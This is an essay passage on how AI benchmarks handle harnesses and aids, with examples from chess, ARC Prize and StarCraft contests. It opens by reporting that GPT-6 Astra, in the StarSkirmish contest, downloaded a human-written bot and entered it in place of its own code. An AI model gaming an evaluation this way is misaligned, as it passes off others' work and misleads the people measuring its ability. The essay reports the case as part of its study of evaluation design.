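
### A borrowed StarCraft bot

In StarSkirmish, a contest run by hobbyists, each language model has one hour to write a C++ program that then plays matches of the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was struggling against its rivals when it downloaded Stardust, a leading bot developed by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen in 2020, and entered that code instead. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the case in *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). The organiser, Kai McPheeters, removed the copied code and let Astra continue. A few hours later, McPheeters said the repaired bot could beat top entrants.

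StarSkirmish allows a dedicated engine as long as the model writes it. If Astra had used Stardust's code, its results would have measured Nielsen's work. Cutting off internet access during the hour would prevent a model from downloading such code, but the model could still reproduce parts of a published bot that it remembers from training. Most people would probably count that as the model's own work.

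### Testing the model or the system

The main argument for withholding aids is that a benchmark score should predict performance on tasks that nobody has prepared for. Opus 4.6's drop from 97.1% to 0% shows how badly a score with a handmade harness can fail to do this. Similarly, ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into its own entry on the community leaderboard, the "Human Intelligence Harness". The entry scored 95.3%, but a user with a new problem wouldn't have such a harness.

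Withholding aids also makes the model use the skill being tested. If part of the difficulty of checkers is noticing a forced capture, a list of legal moves removes that part. If every provider supplies its own harness, a higher score may come from better software around the model.

The argument for testing a model together with its harness is that nobody uses a model without one. Developers can already keep a model's reasoning between requests, so a test that discards it may underestimate what they will get in practice. Discarding it can also make comparisons with people unfair. ARC Prize tries to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. But people remember why they made their last move, while a model whose harness discards its reasoning has to rely on its notes.

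A model also can't take any of these tests without some harness. Even Epoch's simple one includes a reminder to finish. Without that reminder, the score falls for reasons unrelated to chess, as it did for the Claude configurations in version 1. The disagreement is therefore about which aids to include.

The most useful distinction is between aids that work for any task and aids that contain knowledge of a particular task. Retained conversation is a general aid because it contains nothing about a particular game, and a user would also have it for a new problem. A list of legal chess moves or a handmade map is a specific aid because somebody has to build it for each game. Tests of general ability can reasonably allow general aids and withhold specific ones. But anyone choosing a product for one job, such as explaining chess games, should test it with every aid they plan to use.

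Simulators that a model writes for itself are harder to classify. They contain detailed knowledge of one game, but the model acquired that knowledge during the test. They arguably count as part of the model's own performance if the instructions for writing them are the same for every game.

### What to publish with a score

Comparing models requires the same harness, reasoning effort and limits. If providers' own features differ too much for that, the results belong in separate tables, as on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing harnesses requires the same model. *Continual Harness* (Karten) compared two self-improving agents on ARC-AGI-3 with the same model and the same access to the games, and gave neither agent the rules. But one agent was limited to 5,000 actions and the other to 10,000, so a difference in scores could partly reflect the limits.

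Readers can judge the effect of an aid only if the organisers publish results with and without it. ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in several features at once, so comparing their results shows only the combined effect. Kolasani and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of each aid in chess by switching individual aids on and off.

Benchmarks need to report at least two figures for legality: the share of first attempts that are legal and the share of turns that end with a legal move after any retries. Reporting only the second can hide frequent errors. The Lichess Classical leaderboard publishes first-attempt legality but not the number of games lost through illegal moves. ChessBench's coherence measure combines two useful figures into one that is hard to interpret.

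A legal-move rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the prompt. The ChessBench essay reports that giving an unspecified Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its rate from 8% to 73%. On the Lichess Classical leaderboard, every version of Claude Opus chose a legal move on at least 85% of first attempts without such a list. The 8% rate therefore suggests a problem with the set-up, such as the answer format, more than an inability to work out legal moves.

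Two systems with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. On the Lichess Classical leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had a rating of 2243 and cost $0.35 per game, while Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort had a rating of 2178 and cost $3.95. The ratings are too uncertain to say which model is stronger, but the newer Gemini 4 Carbon cost about one-eleventh as much. Running costs for custom harnesses exclude the time developers spent building them. This is true of two entries on the ARC-AGI community leaderboard, one that scored 99.0% for $400 and another that scored 38.1% for $18,000.
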